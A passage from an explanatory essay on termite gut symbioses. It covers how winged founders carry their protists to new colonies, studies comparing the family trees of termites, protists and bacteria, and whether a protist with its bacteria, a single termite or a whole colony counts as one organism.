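Biologists usually attribute the protists' deaths to starvation and drying of the gut. Nalepa argues that Cleveland's later work supports another explanation, a change in the termite's hormones. In *Cryptocercus*, where the protists survive moulting, Cleveland injected adults with a dose of moulting hormone too small to make them moult, and their protists still began to reproduce sexually. A host's hormones can therefore affect its protists directly, though the experiment does not prove that hormones kill them in termites.

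New colonies get their protists from the winged termites that leave the nest to become kings and queens. Unlike workers, these termites keep their protists through their final moult. Inagaki and colleagues found about 9,000 protists before the moult and 8,500 two days after it. In termites kept alone, the number fell to 5,200 by the seventh day.

To test whether workers could replace lost protists, the researchers used oxygen to remove all the protists from newly moulted workers and winged termites, then put both groups with untreated workers. Ten days later, the treated workers had about 126,000 protists each, but the winged termites had none. A winged termite apparently takes to its new colony only the protists it had before its final moult.

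A winged adult carries so few protists that it could easily lose a rare species. *Teranympha mirabilis* made up 0.14 per cent of the protists in workers but 0.27 per cent in the young termites about to become winged adults. In simulations, a random sample had to contain about 6,500 cells from workers to include every kind of protist reliably, but only 3,500 from the young termites. Of 20 winged adults, 17 had more than 3,500 protists and only three had more than 6,500.

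The advantage is smaller than it appears from these thresholds. A random sample of 3,500 worker protists would miss *Teranympha* about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.9986 to the power of 3,500 is about 0.007). At the higher proportion, fewer than one sample in 10,000 would miss it.

Real transmission is also less complete than in the simulation. DNA tests detected another protist, *Dinenympha parva*, in only 72 per cent of winged termites. Having two founders makes transmission more likely because both feed the young. If each founder independently has a 72 per cent chance of carrying the species, about 92 per cent of pairs will include at least one carrier.

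### Comparing the family trees

As with lichens, partners whose lineages have stayed together for millions of years should have matching family trees. Biologists have looked for such matches between termites and protists, protists and their bacteria, and termites and their gut bacteria. A match is evidence that the lineages stayed together, but not that they cooperated, since parasites can diversify with their hosts too.

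Kitade (2016), in *Diversity and evolution of symbiotic protist communities in termites*, describes a 2007 study that found almost identical evolutionary trees for the protist *Pseudotrichonympha* and its termite hosts, but also reports signs that protists have sometimes moved between termite species. *Distinct Patterns of Co-Evolution Among Protist Symbionts of Neoisoptera Termites* (2025) found that a small protist called *Cthulhu* had diversified with its hosts, whereas *Holomastigotoides* had sometimes split into new lineages independently of its hosts and had been lost from some termite lineages. The protists in a termite's gut therefore do not all share one evolutionary history.

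Bacteria have often stayed with their protists because a dividing protist can pass bacteria to both daughter cells. Desai, Strassert and colleagues (2010), in *Strict cospeciation of devescovinid flagellates and Bacteroidales ectosymbionts*, found that the evolutionary trees of one group of protists and the bacteria on their surface closely matched. Noda, Shimizu and colleagues (2018), in *Host-Symbiont Cospeciation of Termite-Gut Cellulolytic Protists of the Genera Teranympha and Eucomonympha*, found a broad match between the trees of the termites, the protists and the bacteria inside the protists. However, the bacteria of *Eucomonympha* seemed to have switched hosts often. Several species of *Eucomonympha* can share one gut, which may make switching easier.

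Protists have also acquired new partners from the bacteria around them. *Complex coevolutionary history of symbiotic Bacteroidales bacteria of various protists* reports that the rod-shaped bacterium on *Mixotricha* is closely related to one that lives on the gut wall of another termite. Other associations are still optional for the protist. *Discovery and genomics of H2-oxidizing/O2-reducing Deferribacterota ectosymbiotic with protists* (February 2026) describes bacteria that live on only some cells of their host species.

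*Evidence of cospeciation between termites and their gut bacteria* (Arora, Buček and colleagues, 2023) compared DNA from 197 termites and one *Cryptocercus*. The study examined 27 groups of microbes known only from termite guts and present in at least ten termite species. The evolutionary trees of 18 groups matched the termites' tree by all three statistical methods.

The researchers made the same calculation for the termites' mitochondrial genes to judge how often the microbes had moved between termite species. Mitochondria do not move between species, so any transfers the method finds among their genes must be errors in the reconstructed trees. Sixteen groups of microbes had estimated transfer rates within the range for mitochondrial genes. This is consistent with mainly vertical transmission but does not rule out occasional moves between species.

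*Microcerotermes*, a genus of higher termites, carries some of the same bacterial lineages on four continents, while other termites living alongside it lack them. This is good evidence that the termite and bacterial evolutionary trees match because termites inherit these bacteria, not because related termites live in the same region and their bacteria cannot spread to others. The researchers chose bacterial groups found only in termites, so the result may not apply to other gut bacteria.

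### The protist, the termite or the colony?

A protist with its permanent internal bacteria is the strongest candidate for an organism in Queller and Strassmann's sense. They accept *Buchnera* and similar bacteria inside cells as part of their hosts. Like *Buchnera*, the bacterium in *Pseudotrichonympha* provides scarce nutrients, has a small genome and depends on its host cell.

Unlike aphids, however, protists pass on much more than a small sample of their bacteria. If a protist with 100,000 bacteria splits them evenly, each daughter cell gets 50,000. The bacteria may still be closely related, because a population can pass through many host divisions without newcomers joining it. *Population Structure of Endomicrobia in Single Host Cells of Termite Gut Flagellates* (Zheng, Dietrich and colleagues, 2015) reports nearly uniform populations of internal bacteria in single *Trichonympha* cells.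 Sex between protists could disrupt this by bringing two bacterial populations into one cell, where they might compete. Nobody has measured how much conflict occurs.

*Mixotricha* is a somewhat weaker case, despite its division of labour. Its surface bacteria have kept genomes about as large as those of free-living relatives, although *Propulsinema* has lost many genes. More importantly, researchers do not know whether the bacteria benefit when *Mixotricha* digests some of them.

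A single worker with its gut microbes is a poorer candidate for being one organism. Between moults it works as a digestive unit, but it loses its protists at each moult and would starve if its nestmates did not replace them. Most workers also leave no offspring, so their gut microbes can reach a new colony only by first passing to a termite that will found one.

The whole colony is a stronger candidate for an organism than a single termite with its microbes, because its members replace one another's lost protists and its winged termites carry the microbes to new colonies. *Selective enrichment of founding reproductive microbiomes allows extensive vertical transmission*, a study of a fungus-farming termite, treats highly integrated termite colonies as individuals on which selection can act. If colonies with better microbes start more new colonies, selection can favour those microbes too.

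But sharing fluid also lets microbes compete throughout the colony. Fu and colleagues suggest that a *Mixotricha* consortium that helps its termite more might spread faster among nestmates. A consortium that grows faster could also spread, even if it helps the termites less. The colony is therefore a better candidate than the single termite for a unit that reproduces with its microbes, but it has more opportunities for conflict than a single protist does.

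Queller and Strassmann classify termites with their bacteria and protists as partnerships that are not organisms. They acknowledge some vertical transmission and some control of conflict, but argue that the diversity of microbes makes lasting cooperation without conflict unlikely. One of the two studies they cite for this concerns higher termites, which have no protists, so it is weak evidence about termites that do.

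Later work has strengthened the case for inheritance. Arora and colleagues found bacterial lineages that had probably stayed with termites for tens of millions of years, and Inagaki and colleagues showed how founders keep their protists, but neither study measured conflict. Cleveland's experiments give some support to Queller and Strassmann's conclusion, since *Leidyopsis* multiplied when a rival disappeared and *Streblomastix* did nothing measurable for the termite. That conclusion is reasonable for a termite and its whole gut community, but it does not settle whether a protist and its internal bacteria form an organism within that community.

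Higher termites, whose main lineages arose about 50 million years ago, have lost the gut protists that their ancestors relied on for perhaps 100 million years. They live with gut bacteria instead, and some also farm fungi or eat soil. They flourished after those protist lineages died out in their guts, so the evolutionary fates of termites and protists were not permanently tied. This does not prove that the protists were never part of the same organism, since a lineage can lose a body part, as snakes lost their legs.
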